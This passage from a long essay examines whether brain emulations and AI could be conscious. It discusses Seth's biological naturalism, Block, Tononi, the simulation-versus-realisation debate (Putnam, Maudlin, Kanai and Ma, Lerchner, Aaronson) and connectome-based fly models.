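He then extends the idea down to single cells with the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. There are far more ways for an organism's parts to be arranged that are fatal than ways that keep it alive, so it has to stay within a narrow range of states. It cannot directly measure how unusual its situation is. But it can reduce a related quantity, called free energy:

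*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability of the sensory signals *s* according to the organism's own model of the world, so the first term is large when the signals are surprising. *D* measures how far the organism's guess about the signals' causes is from the best possible guess, and is never negative. The organism can lower *F* by improving its guess, which reduces *D*, or by acting to make its signals less surprising, as an animal does when it shivers.

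A cell also keeps itself within a narrow range of states by rebuilding its parts and maintaining its boundary. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory is not autopoietic because it doesn't produce itself. Seth argues that one continuous process runs from metabolism in the cell to perception in the whole animal, with no level that separates program from hardware. He also suggests that a formless feeling of being alive may underlie all other experiences.

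Seth acknowledges that scientists dispute the free energy principle, especially its larger claims. But his argument has a more serious gap even if the principle is right. Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* reports how the philosopher Leonard Dung laid out this kind of argument in a reply to Seth:

1. Only living systems can have a certain feature.
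2. Experience requires that feature.
3. So only living systems can have experiences.

Critics have attacked both premises. Schwitzgebel contends that a robot could produce and maintain itself, and that desktop computers arguably do so already. Against the second premise, Matthias Michel objects that sponges, bacteria and yeast also minimise free energy, and that people keep breathing and digesting under general anaesthesia. Steve Fleming and Nick Shea add that predictive processing probably occurs throughout the brain, whether or not the result is conscious.

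These examples leave the second premise without support, but they don't refute it, since experience might require something that unconscious systems also have. Nobody stays conscious for long without a blood supply, for example, but a person under anaesthesia has one too. Seth's account of emotion may well explain why so many experiences concern the state of the body, but it doesn't follow that a system making predictions about the body has to be alive. A good emulation would copy those predictions too.

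Seth also says that his view is no more speculative than computational functionalism, because all known conscious systems are alive. That seems fair, but it gives his view little advantage. All known conscious systems are also made of cells and have an evolutionary history, and the animals we know best all have brains organised in certain ways. Observing more animals would not show which of these features matter for consciousness.

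### Block's mechanisms below the level of computation

Block places less weight on life than Seth does, though the two are often grouped together. He distinguishes a computational role from its realiser, the mechanism that fills the role. For example, electrical relays and mechanical gears can both add two numbers, but by different mechanisms. Block suggests that experience may depend on the particular mechanisms brains use to carry out their computations.

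Block contrasted himself with Seth in a January 2026 podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, saying, "I am not a substrate dependence person." He would see no obstacle to neurons built from other materials supporting experience, provided they worked by similar mechanisms. Block accepted Carroll's analogy that the difference between an abacus and an electronic calculator might matter, but whether the abacus is wood or iron would not.

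Block's main candidate is electrochemical signalling. Signals in our brains are mostly electrical within cells and chemical between them, and converting from one to the other seems roundabout. Block points to comb jellies, marine animals that have a largely electrical nervous system at one stage of life. He thinks that design was an evolutionary dead end, while animals with electrochemical signalling became far more complex. He calls his proposal speculative and says the evidence about early animals is still changing.

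Even if Block is right about evolution, chemical synapses may have succeeded because of what they let brains do, such as learn, and an emulation could reproduce that. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) reports that Block considers both learning and inhibition, in which one neuron quiets another, but admits that electrical synapses can inhibit too. The post also argues that every realiser, meaning the physical thing that carries out a function, has a causal role of its own at a lower level. For instance, a chemical synapse carries out part of a computation, and its molecules have roles in how the synapse works. A functionalist could therefore accept much of what Block says and require an emulation to copy the brain in finer detail.

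Block could reply that at some point there are no more roles to describe, only the physical mechanism. He does not claim to know that experience depends on that mechanism. He told Carroll that when we judge whether an unfamiliar being is conscious, we have to extrapolate from ourselves, either from our computations or from the mechanisms beneath them. He gives each option a 50 percent chance.

A theory based on computation may imply that clever machines are more likely than insects to have experiences, while one based on biological mechanisms may imply the reverse. On a biological theory, a fly could have experiences that its emulation lacked. But Block's doubts extend to some animals. His list of publications gives the title of his reply to Seth as "A Speculative Argument against Consciousness in AI (and Perhaps Some Invertebrates)".

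### Four processes in living brains

Biological naturalists also cite physiological details that computer models usually omit. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel distinguishes two claims that such details might support. The first is that computers can never match some important ability of conscious animals, because they lack a biological process the ability requires. The second is that a computer could match all these abilities and still feel nothing, because experience requires the process itself. A convincing emulation of a frog would refute the first claim but not the second.

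Nitric oxide is a gas that carries signals between neurons. It does not need a synapse, because it passes through cell membranes. Rosa Cao uses it as one of her examples against replacing neurons with chips. As Seth reports her point, the chips would have to detect the gas at an infeasible number of places. An emulation could instead divide the simulated tissue into tiny cubes and calculate how much gas moves from each cube to the next. This could take enormous computing power, and a connectome alone would not supply the data. But Cao's example shows only that nitric oxide affects what neurons do, so an accurate model may need to include it.

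**Reactive oxygen.** Neurons often fire for no apparent reason, even though each spike costs energy. Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), in *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis*, propose that some of these spikes protect the cell. Their theory works as follows:

1. Structures called mitochondria produce ATP, the molecule that supplies a cell with energy. To make it they need ADP, which is what remains after the cell has used ATP.
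2. When a neuron receives little input, it uses little ATP, so ADP runs short and production stalls.
3. Electrons then escape from the stalled machinery and form reactive oxygen species, which can be toxic.
4. A spike uses up ATP, which supplies fresh ADP and gets production moving again.

Very high energy use also increases reactive oxygen, so a neuron in that condition should fire less. Chintaluri and Vogels hypothesize that some spikes have a protective role and explore the idea in five computer models. They note that researchers have seen reactive oxygen rise during low energy use in other types of cell, but never in neurons. Seth therefore overstates their work when he describes it as showing that some spikes have this role.

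If confirmed, the theory would matter a great deal for emulation, because tracking each neuron's energy supply might provide some of the background activity that the fly model lacks. But Chintaluri and Vogels simulated the process in a program, so it is a poor example of something that programs must leave out. Nothing in the theory suggests that a spike fired to remove toxins feels different from any other.

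**Electromagnetic fields.** Electric currents in neurons produce weak fields, which may affect when other neurons fire. Peter Godfrey-Smith cites this effect as a reason to expect that a brain with silicon parts would behave differently from a living one. According to course slides from Sorbonne Université, he also argues that large-scale brain rhythms have the right shape to support experience, because many influences alter them at once, just as perception, mood and memory blend in a single experience.

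A computer can calculate a brain's fields and their effects on its neurons without producing a brain-like field. If an experience is such a field, as some theorists propose, then an emulation on ordinary hardware lacks it. The evidence that fields influence neurons does not support the stronger claim that experiences are fields, because a program can model that influence. Godfrey-Smith's point about rhythms concerns experience more directly. But a faithful emulation would have the same rhythms in its simulated activity, so he would need a further reason to think that only the physical rhythms matter.

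**Metabolism.** The biochemist Nick Lane comes closest to linking a metabolic process with experience. As Seth describes Lane's theory, mitochondria produce surprisingly strong electromagnetic fields, which may influence the firing of neurons and help to generate conscious states. Lane also proposes that anaesthetics remove experience by disrupting the metabolic processes in mitochondria that produce these fields.

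Even then, we could not tell whether experience needs metabolism or only the brain activity that metabolism supports. Anaesthesia and dreamless sleep also change brain activity.

So the physiology adds to the list of processes that an accurate emulation may need to include, but it gives very little reason to think that an emulation with all of them would still lack something needed for experience.

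### Mortal computation

Another argument for the importance of the brain's material accepts that brains compute. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in 2022 for computation that cannot outlive the hardware that carries it out. Ordinary software is "immortal" in this sense, because one can copy it to a new machine when the old one breaks. Seth uses the distinction to argue roughly as follows:

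1. Software can run identically on different machines only if each machine keeps every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0.
2. This requires constant error correction, which costs energy.
3. Brains are so energy-efficient that they cannot be working this way.
4. So if brains compute, their computations probably depend on the particular tissue that carries them out.
5. If experience depends on those computations, software that can run on any machine is unlikely to reproduce it.

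A real chip can depend on its material in a similar way. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used a trial-and-error search modelled on evolution to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the designs worked only because of where their components lay relative to the power supply. Others depended on the room's temperature, so Thompson tried developing them in fridges set to different temperatures.

Copying the settings of one of Thompson's chips to another chip might well fail, because the settings leave out the physical quirks that made the first one work. But an engineer could still simulate the first chip, including its layout, power supply and temperature, though the simulation would use much more energy than the chip. Similarly, steps 1 to 4 may show that a brain's "software" cannot simply be moved to another machine, but they do not rule out a computer emulating the brain together with its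 quirks.

Seth replies that such a simulation would carry out a different computation from the brain's, and might not match it exactly. But the usual standard for emulation doesn't require an exact match. Whether the difference in computation matters depends on how one understands computational functionalism. If experience requires the very same physical steps, the simulation would not have experiences, but if it requires only the same pattern of causes and effects among the simulated neurons, the simulation may have them, however much energy it uses.

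Seth discusses a related puzzle raised by Johannes Kleiner, who argues that if computational functionalism is true, the computations behind experience must be mortal. Yet some readings of functionalism also imply that a good enough simulation of a mortal computation should be conscious, even if it runs on an ordinary computer. Seth thinks that either simulating a mortal computation is not enough for consciousness or computational functionalism is false. A functionalist could instead reject Kleiner's argument.

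### The 2026 article in Nature

In October 2026, Seth, Block and Tononi published an article in *Nature* arguing that AI on silicon chips is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. According to Fleming's *Unconscious by default?* (2026), they give three main reasons: intelligence is different from consciousness, computational functionalism is doubtful, and several theories tie consciousness to a physical substrate. They conclude that researchers should assume by default that AI is not conscious.

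The three agree about today's computers for different reasons, and they would disagree about other machines.

| | What experience depends on | Could a machine that isn't alive have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seth | The processes by which living things maintain themselves | No |
| Block | Possibly the mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations | Yes, at least if its mechanisms are similar enough |
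| Tononi | Integrated cause-effect structure | Yes, if its hardware has the right structure |

Seth notes that life is not special if integrated information theory is right. A neuromorphic chip with the brain's causal structure would therefore meet Tononi's conditions for experience but not Seth's. Their agreement supports biological naturalism less than three authors arguing for the same theory would.

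The article calls consciousness in AI "extraordinarily unlikely", at least on the digital, silicon-based systems in use today. That confidence is also hard to reconcile with the even odds Block gave, when speaking to Carroll nine months earlier in January, that computations are what matter. For a chatbot, the two positions are compatible if it probably carries out the wrong computations. But a faithful emulation of a human brain carries out the right ones by definition, so on Block's odds it would have about an even chance of having experiences.

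Fleming, a cognitive neuroscientist, objects to the article's first argument because it defines intelligence to include performing any function, so every ability a scientist could measure in a machine counts as intelligence rather than consciousness. For an emulation, this would mean that reproducing a person's attention, memory or self-knowledge could never count as evidence that it has experiences. Fleming thinks it is an empirical question whether such abilities need biological detail, and that if they do, computers might one day reproduce that detail.

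The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell replied on 2 November in *Could AI become conscious?* (2026). He agrees that current AI systems are probably not conscious but finds extending that conclusion to future systems "a stretch". He also rejects the idea that the brain is a computer in the narrow sense of a device that strings together yes-or-no logical operations. Neuroscientists can still describe what brain circuits do in general terms, such as tracking which way an animal is heading or gathering enough evidence to make a decision. They often simulate these operations on digital computers without assuming that the brain performs them digitally.

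Mitchell therefore favours non-computational functionalism, on which experience depends on what the brain's processes do, even if those processes are not digital computations. This view undercuts Seth's argument from the limits of Turing machines to the importance of life, because even if the brain is not a digital computer, something non-living might still be able to do what the brain does. Seth's article discusses this kind of functionalism, but he expects that few materials other than living tissue could carry out the relevant functions.

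Mitchell mainly objects that nobody has identified the biological "special sauce". The *Nature* article mentions electrochemical synapses, electromagnetic fields, metabolism and autopoiesis, but he finds no real evidence or argument that any of them matters for consciousness. He makes allowance for the article's brevity, but says the longer papers by Seth and Block also offer little direct evidence. His criticism is consistent with the physiological evidence, which concerns how neurons behave.

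His view still doesn't guarantee that emulations would have experiences, and the "Well, maybe…" at the end of Mitchell's title seems about right. A program connected to a robot can actually keep track of the robot's heading, so for some functions a digital copy is as good as the original. If other functions depend on continuous interactions that a program only approximates, a non-computational functionalist has to decide whether the approximation performs the function.

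### An emulation with a body and a metabolism

Programmers might try to add what biological naturalists say is missing by giving an emulated fly a complete simulated body, in which simulated cells consume simulated sugar, repair their membranes and die if they run out of energy. Unlike Eon's fly, this one would get hungry and look for food.

Seth accepts that a virtual body would be enough if computation is enough for experience. He thinks it would not be enough, because a simulation has no real metabolism, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. If the simulated fly starves, the computer keeps running. Living things stop existing if they fail to maintain themselves, so they have what Seth, borrowing from other researchers, calls "skin in the game".

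He also considers a weaker form of biological naturalism, on which experience depends on functions that are not computations, such as field effects or precise timing, and only living things can perform them. On this version, adding a simulated metabolism to the program would still not guarantee experience. But if somebody built artificial hardware that performed those functions, this argument for requiring life would fail.

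The stronger form, which Seth prefers, requires the living material itself. He allows that what looks like an intrinsic property of living matter might turn out to be functional organisation at a finer scale. He says life would still matter then, because of the properties that make us call something alive. But if those properties are organisational, a functionalist can ask why a sufficiently detailed emulation would lack them. Seth has to answer that the organisation must involve real energy and real materials.

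A robot could meet part of that demand. Engineers might connect the emulated fly's hunger to a real battery, so that the machine shut down for good if it failed to recharge. Seth grants that a robot could have real needs like this and regulate itself to meet them, but he denies that this is autopoiesis, because the robot would not continually rebuild its own parts. A robot that did so might count as alive in his sense. But it would be regulating a body of metal and batteries, so it would have to depart from the fly's own organisation to meet his condition for having experiences.

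## Whether a simulated brain is only a description of a brain

Seth's remark that a simulated storm makes nothing wet is one of many similar objections. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) gives the examples of a simulated furnace, which heats no room, and a simulated stomach, which digests no lunch. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) uses the example of photosynthesis, which a graphics chip can model accurately from start to finish without producing any sugar. In each case the computer only describes the thing it simulates. On this view, a simulation of a brain with a toothache likewise describes the brain without producing any pain.

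But some simulations do the very thing they simulate. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds. If you enter 7 and 5 to be added, it gives 12, and it would be odd to call this a merely simulated 12. A game of chess against a simulated player is still a game of chess. Adding and playing chess consist of steps in a certain pattern, and the simulation goes through those steps, whereas a simulated storm lacks the wind and water that make up a storm.

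The storm analogy therefore can't settle the question by itself. It shows that simulating a thing doesn't always reproduce it. To apply this to experience, a critic has to assume that experience is more like rain than addition, which functionalists deny. Functionalists who rely on the calculator analogy make the opposite assumption.

Kanai and Ma add that although simulated water doesn't wet the computer, it can dissolve simulated salt and make a simulated body float. This is a fair point about where to look for experience, since any pain would be felt by the simulated fly and not by the computer running it. But it doesn't show that the simulated fly feels anything.

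### Putnam's rock and Maudlin's Olympia

The calculator example assumes that there is a fact about which computation a machine carries out. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that this is much less clear than it seems. On a simple definition, an object implements a computation if we can map its physical states to the computation's states so that the object's changes of state match the computation's. If *f* is the mapping and the object goes from state *p* to state *p*′, the computation must go from *f*(*p*) to *f*(*p*′).

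A rock can be described as implementing a computation that alternates between two states, A, B, A, B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its atoms jiggle and its temperature drifts. At four successive moments, it is in four different states, *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>3</sub> and *r*<sub>4</sub>. If "A" means being in *r*<sub>1</sub> or *r*<sub>3</sub>, and "B" means being in *r*<sub>2</sub> or *r*<sub>4</sub>, then the rock goes through A, B, A, B. The same method works for a sequence of any length, including the states that a brain goes through during a toothache. If implementing the right computation is enough for experience, and a mapping like this is enough to implement it, then the rock also experiences a toothache.

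Chalmers answered that the matching must also cover what the object would have done in other circumstances. A calculator that has just added 7 and 5 would have given 13 if you had entered 7 and 6. The matching for the rock covers only the four moments that happened, so it implies nothing about what the rock would do with a different input. Chalmers also requires a separate component of the object for each component of the computation, which makes accidental matches far harder to find.

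This answer faces a problem, which the philosopher Tim Maudlin illustrated in 1989 with an imaginary machine called Olympia. Olympia can go through only one run of a computation, like a music box that plays one tune. It fails Chalmers's test because it can't respond to a different input. So Maudlin attaches backup machinery that would take over if the input differed from the expected one. The input doesn't differ on the actual run, so the backup machinery never moves. Yet Olympia passes the test with the machinery attached and fails if someone jams it, even though everything that happens during the run is the same. So if computation is what matters for experience, whether Olympia feels anything during the run depends on parts that do nothing during it.

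Functionalists face one of two problems. If only actual events matter, it is hard to rule out that a rock runs the same computation as a brain. If possible events matter too, idle parts can determine whether a system feels anything. The second problem seems easier to accept. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and in integrated information theory, silent neurons can also contribute to experience. But a disposition like fragility usually comes from an object's own material, while Olympia's comes from machinery that was added to it.

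### Four relations between a computer and a brain

Ryota Kanai, a neuroscientist at the company Araya, and the philosopher Shuqin Ma try to say exactly what a simulated brain would need. They distinguish four relations that the word "simulation" tends to blur:

| Relation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| External simulation | An observer can interpret the machine's states as standing for the brain's states |
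| Implementation | Some matching of states preserves the changes, across the relevant inputs and disturbances and not just on one run |
| Intrinsic realisation | The machine implements the computation, and the matched states are real causal distinctions in the machine, not groupings that an observer chose |
| Duplication | The machine has the brain's physical make-up as well as its organisation |

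Kanai and Ma think that intrinsic realisation is the relation that matters for experience. The storm objection shows that a simulation is not a duplicate of what it simulates, but it leaves open whether a simulation could realise the same organisation.

A simulation can match a brain's behaviour without realising the brain. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) asks what would justify calling a perfect predictor of a person a mere model, when it responds to every situation exactly as that person would. One answer is to examine the predictor's internal workings. Kanai and Ma had earlier defined a system's functional states by its overall inputs and outputs alone. They now think that definition is incomplete, because it doesn't distinguish a brain from an enormous table of replies.

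They illustrate this with a system that has two on-off parts, *x* and *y*, and an on-off input, *u*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *y*(*t*)

*y*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) ⊕ *u*(*t*)

The symbol ⊕ means that *y* takes the old value of *x*, flipped if the input is 1. The output is *x*. If both parts start at 0 and the input is 1 once and then only 0s, the output is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. If someone holds *y* at 0 after the first step, the output is 0 throughout.

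Four devices can produce the original output. One has two registers that update each other. An unfolded circuit has a separate part for each variable at each moment, so signals only travel forwards. A lookup table lists the right output for every history of inputs. A recording plays back 0, 0, 1, 0, 1.

| Device | Right output on this run | Right output for other inputs | Responds correctly when someone holds *y* at 0 |
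|---|---|---|---|
| Two registers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unfolded circuit | Yes | Yes, up to a fixed length | Only if someone holds many parts at once |
| Lookup table | Yes | Yes | No, because nothing in it plays the role of *y* |
| Recording | Yes | No | No |

The verdicts on the table and the recording are convincing, but the unfolded circuit is a harder case. Kanai and Ma rule it out as a match because no single part plays the role of *y* the whole time. Yet in their reply to integrated information theory, they insist that a unit can be a combination of several physical elements. They would have to explain why all the *y* parts of the unfolded circuit can't together count as one unit. They do say it is an open question whether a lasting part of this kind matters for experience.

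### A conditional result

Kanai and Ma then state the general condition. Let *s* be a state of the brain *B*, *a* an intervention such as stimulating a neuron, and *ω* the inputs that follow. Write Δ<sub>*B*</sub>(*s*, *a*, *ω*) for the state that results. A machine *M* realises the brain's organisation only if there is a one-to-one translation *h*, for states, interventions and inputs, such that

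*h*(Δ<sub>*B*</sub>(*s*, *a*, *ω*)) = Δ<sub>*M*</sub>(*h*(*s*), *h*(*a*), *h*(*ω*))

In words, disturbing the brain and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and disturbing the machine. Measurements of the inner parts have to correspond as well. The main result follows in three steps:

1. Suppose that a system's experiences depend only on its intrinsic causal and computational organisation.
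2. Suppose that a machine realises the same organisation as a conscious brain.
3. Then the machine has the same experiences as the brain.

Kanai and Ma acknowledge that the proof is almost immediate once one accepts the definitions. The theorem supports neither of the two suppositions that functionalists and their opponents disagree about: that experience depends on organisation, and that some digital computer has the right organisation.

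Real brains are noisy, so no machine would match one exactly. Kanai and Ma therefore add an approximate version. If two organisations differ by less than *ε*, and a change in organisation never changes experience by more than *L* times as much, then the experiences differ by less than *Lε*. Nobody knows how to measure either kind of difference, or whether *L* is small. If a tiny change in organisation could switch experience off, as integrated information theory allows, there may be no such *L*. The detailed constructions also cover only systems with a finite number of states, separate time steps and no randomness.

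They conclude that a critic has to name the feature a simulation lacks, and can't just point out that it is a simulation. That is right as a reply to the storm analogy. It is less of a problem for Seth, who names metabolism, or Tononi, who names integrated cause-effect structure. Both still need evidence that these features matter, but functionalists also need evidence for the first supposition.

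### Lerchner's abstraction fallacy

Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind thinks he can rule out experience in computers without a theory of consciousness, by asking what computation is. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Physical quantities in a machine, such as voltages, vary continuously.
2. They count as symbols only if somebody sorts them into a finite alphabet, such as 0 and 1.
3. Only a being that already has experiences can do this sorting, because it needs concepts, and concepts come from experience.
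4. So computation presupposes experience and cannot produce it.

Lerchner calls the being in step 3 a "mapmaker". To show that a machine's physics doesn't fix its computation, he describes a device that steps through a series of voltages. Decoded with one key, the series is a melody; with another, the same melody backwards; and with a third, a stream of share prices.

He doesn't claim that only living things can be conscious. He thinks an artificial system might have experiences, but because of its physical constitution rather than the program it ran. He also denies that a robot body would help make a simulated brain conscious, since connecting a weather model to live sensors doesn't turn it into the atmosphere.

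The melody example shows that the voltages have no fixed meaning. Functionalists can agree, because on their view experience depends on how the states affect one another, not on what anyone takes them to stand for. Whether we call the voltages notes or prices, changing one would have the same effect on the device. Lerchner replies that even the grouping of voltages into states comes from a mapmaker. But a transistor in a working chip responds in nearly the same way to a range of voltages, whether or not anyone is there to interpret them, and Lerchner accepts that machines settle into stable physical states of this kind. Beyond that, functionalists mainly need a way to choose among groupings at different levels of detail, a problem that Kanai and Ma also leave open.

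Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches only because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because something hurts. But the same is true of a neuron's firing. He would say that pain in a living creature consists of physical processes, so it can cause things. A functionalist can say that pain in an emulation also consists of physical processes, arranged in a certain pattern. To reject this, Lerchner has to assume that the pattern isn't enough for pain, which is what he set out to prove.

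His reply to the fading qualia argument has a narrower flaw. He objects to chips that copy only a neuron's electrical firing, and compares them to a mechanical heart, which pumps blood but doesn't release a real heart's hormones. But the chips in Chalmers's argument also have to reproduce the chemical signals.

### The fly program on a laptop

A real program makes these distinctions easier to judge. The fly model by Shiu and colleagues stores two main numbers for each neuron, its voltage and its synaptic input, or about 255,000 numbers in total. At eight bytes each, they would take up about two megabytes, and a laptop would store each neuron's voltage as a pattern of charge in 64 memory cells.

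A neuron's counterpart in the laptop doesn't stay in one place. To update the neuron's voltage, the processor copies the stored number into its own circuits, calculates a new one and writes it back, and the operating system may move the data to another part of the memory. The laptop may not qualify if realisation requires one lasting physical part for each neuron, as the treatment of the unfolded circuit suggests, but it does if there only has to be some definite set of memory cells at each moment whose state plays the neuron's role.

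Suppose somebody overwrites one neuron's voltage with a value above the threshold. The program registers a spike, and the voltages of the neurons which that neuron connects to soon rise or fall. The contents of the memory cause this, whether or not anyone watches or knows that the numbers stand for neurons. The laptop therefore implements the model's equations in a way that a rock doesn't.

Experiments can test whether the same intervention would work this way in a fly, and Shiu and colleagues in effect made this comparison when they tested the model's feeding predictions on live flies. Other interventions, such as a dose of serotonin, have no counterpart in the program. So the program realises at most a small part of a fly's organisation, which is a much better reason to doubt that it feels anything than the fact that it is a simulation.

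The laptop can also be disturbed in ways that have no counterpart in the fly. The program may use the same arithmetic circuit to update one neuron after another, and a fault in that circuit would corrupt all of them. A fly has no part that does the calculating for all its neurons. Findlay and colleagues analysed their 117-unit computer at the hardware level. Kanai and Ma object that treating hardware elements as the units is itself a choice made from outside. Their objection seems hasty, since a transistor is a real causal part if anything is. But the patterns in memory also have real effects, and nobody has shown that only one of these levels can matter.

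### Recordings, tables and encryption

Aaronson has collected strange ways of running a simulated brain. In his talk *Can computers become conscious?*, he says that anyone who claims to understand consciousness should be able to say which of them would produce it. These cases are good tests of the view that consciousness depends on causal organisation.

Suppose a computer runs an emulation once, saves every state to disk, and later loads the saved states back into memory one by one. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, a forum post, tentatively accepts that the mind would be conscious during the replay, because the memory goes through exactly the same states. On Kanai and Ma's account it would not be conscious, because the states no longer produce one another. If you changed a neuron's voltage during the replay, the next state would still load from disk unchanged.

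Running a simulation can be hard to distinguish from replaying it. *The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) describes a machine that stamps each state of a simulation into the sand as a new row, and then repeats the simulation underneath. During the repeat, it sets its stamp by copying the old row and then does the calculation, which leaves the stamp unchanged because the copy was already right. Like the extra machinery in Olympia, the calculation seems to contribute nothing, although here the machinery moves. Yet without the calculation, the second run is a mere copy. Calculating and copying would give different results only if someone tampered with the new rows, because the calculation would then correct the stamp and plain copying would not.

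Kanai and Ma try to deal with Olympia by requiring that any part which would respond to a change must also help to produce the present state. This excludes the idle backups, but it makes silent neurons a problem. If a program updates every neuron in the fly model at every step, even the silent ones help to produce the present state. A faster program might skip them until a signal arrives and give the same results. It would be strange if speeding up the code removed part of the fly's experience. Kanai and Ma could say that a neuron contributes by staying silent, but then Olympia's idle backups would seem to contribute too, and the requirement would no longer exclude them.

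**A lookup table.** In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson imagines a database that lists a brain's response to every possible sequence of stimuli. He asks whether it would produce experience, and whether that depends on anyone looking anything up. Like Schwitzgebel's rulebook, the table would be enormous. If the input updated every 15 milliseconds, as in Eon's fly, a table covering one second of a single on-off sensor would need about 2<sup>66</sup> entries, or 7 × 10<sup>19</sup>. On Kanai and Ma's account, the table fails whether or not anyone consults it, and so does a connectome that is stored in a file but not run.

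**Encryption.** Aaronson's favourite case comes from his former student Andy Drucker. In this thought experiment, an emulation runs under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The only decryption key is in another galaxy, so to anyone here the computer would appear to turn one meaningless string into another.

*homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, a forum post from October 2025, starts with an encrypted program whose decryption key is nearby. In that case, encryption is just another layer of software, so anyone who thinks the unencrypted program is conscious has little reason to deny that the encrypted one is. Moving the key to another galaxy would not change anything inside the computer.

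The intervention test gives a similar result. In some of these schemes the encryption key is public and only the decryption key is secret, so an experimenter could encrypt a new voltage for one simulated neuron and replace the old one with it. The hidden emulation would then continue as an altered brain would, though nobody without the secret key could see the effect. The causal organisation seems to be there even if no one can find it. One objection is that a vast number of different strings stand for the same voltage, so the grouping is no longer the machine's own. But ordinary binary code doesn't look like a voltage either, and being harder for us to read seems a poor reason to think that the encrypted version has no experiences.

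Accepting this has odd consequences. Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* reports a thought experiment by the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Alice wants to read some encrypted emails without the key, so she uploads herself, encrypts the upload, and feeds it the emails. Inside the encryption, she supposedly reads them in plain text. She can't tell anyone outside what they say, so the code remains unbroken and there is no contradiction.

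Aaronson also offers a way to dismiss most of these cases, though without much conviction that it is correct. He suggests that a conscious system must continually and irreversibly amplify microscopic events into lasting large-scale records. Such a system might be impossible to copy exactly. An ordinary computer has what he calls a "clean digital abstraction layer", a level at which one can copy it and predict it very well while treating everything below as noise. On his proposal, a table, an encrypted brain or an emulation on such a machine would not be conscious.

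Aaronson admits that he has no convincing independent argument for this condition beyond the number of puzzles it would remove. He would have to give it up if scientists learned to copy living brains and predict them as well as they can predict computers, because it would then imply that people aren't conscious either.

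## How much biological detail an emulation would need

Whole-brain emulation assumes that a brain's activity can be simulated at some level of detail without modelling anything finer, as a computer's can be at the level of bits. It is unclear whether a brain has such a level and, if it does, whether it is the level of neurons, ion channels or molecules.

How much detail to include also depends on what the emulation is for. An emulation that lost all memory of one summer would be an inaccurate copy of a person, but amnesia doesn't stop people from having experiences, so experience might need less detail than a faithful copy does. It might also need more, because if Seth is right, a model could do everything an animal does and still lack the living processes that experience requires. For Chalmers, experience and a faithful copy need roughly the same detail, because his principle covers any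 duplicate that copies a brain finely enough to determine everything the brain is disposed to do. Anyone who accepts that principle can use evidence about what determines a brain's activity to judge what an emulation needs for experience.

### What wiring predicts about a fly's vision

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tested how well a model based on a wiring map could predict neural activity. They modelled the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type share the same values, which reduced the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses to 734 numbers.

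The researchers set these 734 values by training the model on film clips. An algorithm adjusted the values until a second network, the decoder, could estimate from the neurons' activity how the image was moving. The decoder received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself.

The team trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies that they had not used in training. Experimenters already knew, for 32 cell types, whether the cell responds to light getting brighter or dimmer. The median prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5 as the cells that first detect the direction of motion.

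Both the wiring and the training mattered. Models with the real wiring and random values predicted most responses to brightness but did poorly on direction. Trained models that specified only which cell types connect, and not which neurons, also did poorly. So did models that merged all excitatory types into one and all inhibitory types into another. Shiu and colleagues got good results for feeding by treating neurons as identical, but that simplification would probably fail for motion detection, which depends on some signals arriving later than others.

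The wiring, with its 1.5 million connections, and the training together did not fully determine the models' activity. In some of the 50 models, T4c cells responded to upward motion, as real ones do. In others they responded to downward motion, and in a third group they had no preferred direction. The average error on the training task was 5.297 for the correct group and 5.316 for the reversed one, a difference of less than 0.4 percent. In the reversed models, two types of cell that inhibit T4c had swapped their responses to light and dark. Keeping only the models with the correct T4c response also corrected those two types, so one measurement from living cells was enough to resolve this ambiguity.

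Lappalainen and colleagues think the approach worked partly because the fly's neurons are sparsely connected, which leaves fewer ways to do the task. They tested this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. For each network, they trained a copy that was given the same wiring but not the connection strengths. The median correlation between the copy's activity and the original's was 0.85 when 10 percent of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80 percent did. Adding rough estimates of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

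A model's success at a task doesn't show that its exact wiring was responsible. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, randomly rewired the same fly model without changing how many incoming and outgoing connections each neuron had. After five training steps, the real and rewired versions had almost the same error on a motion task, 0.516 and 0.517. This undermines claims that models with real wiring learn faster, but it is a weak test of whether the wiring matters. Training never lasted more than ten steps, the rewiring moved at most a third of the connections, and Dhiman did not compare the models' cells with recordings from flies.

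### How many neurons to record

If one measurement can correct several cell types, a modest number of recordings might fill in much of what a map leaves out. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this with pairs of artificial networks. One, the teacher, stands in for a real brain. The other, the student, has the same wiring but lacks information about the teacher's individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. The researchers trained the student to match a few of the teacher's neurons and then checked its predictions for the rest. The predictions were well above chance, but the student failed to predict the remaining neurons when it didn't have the teacher's wiring.

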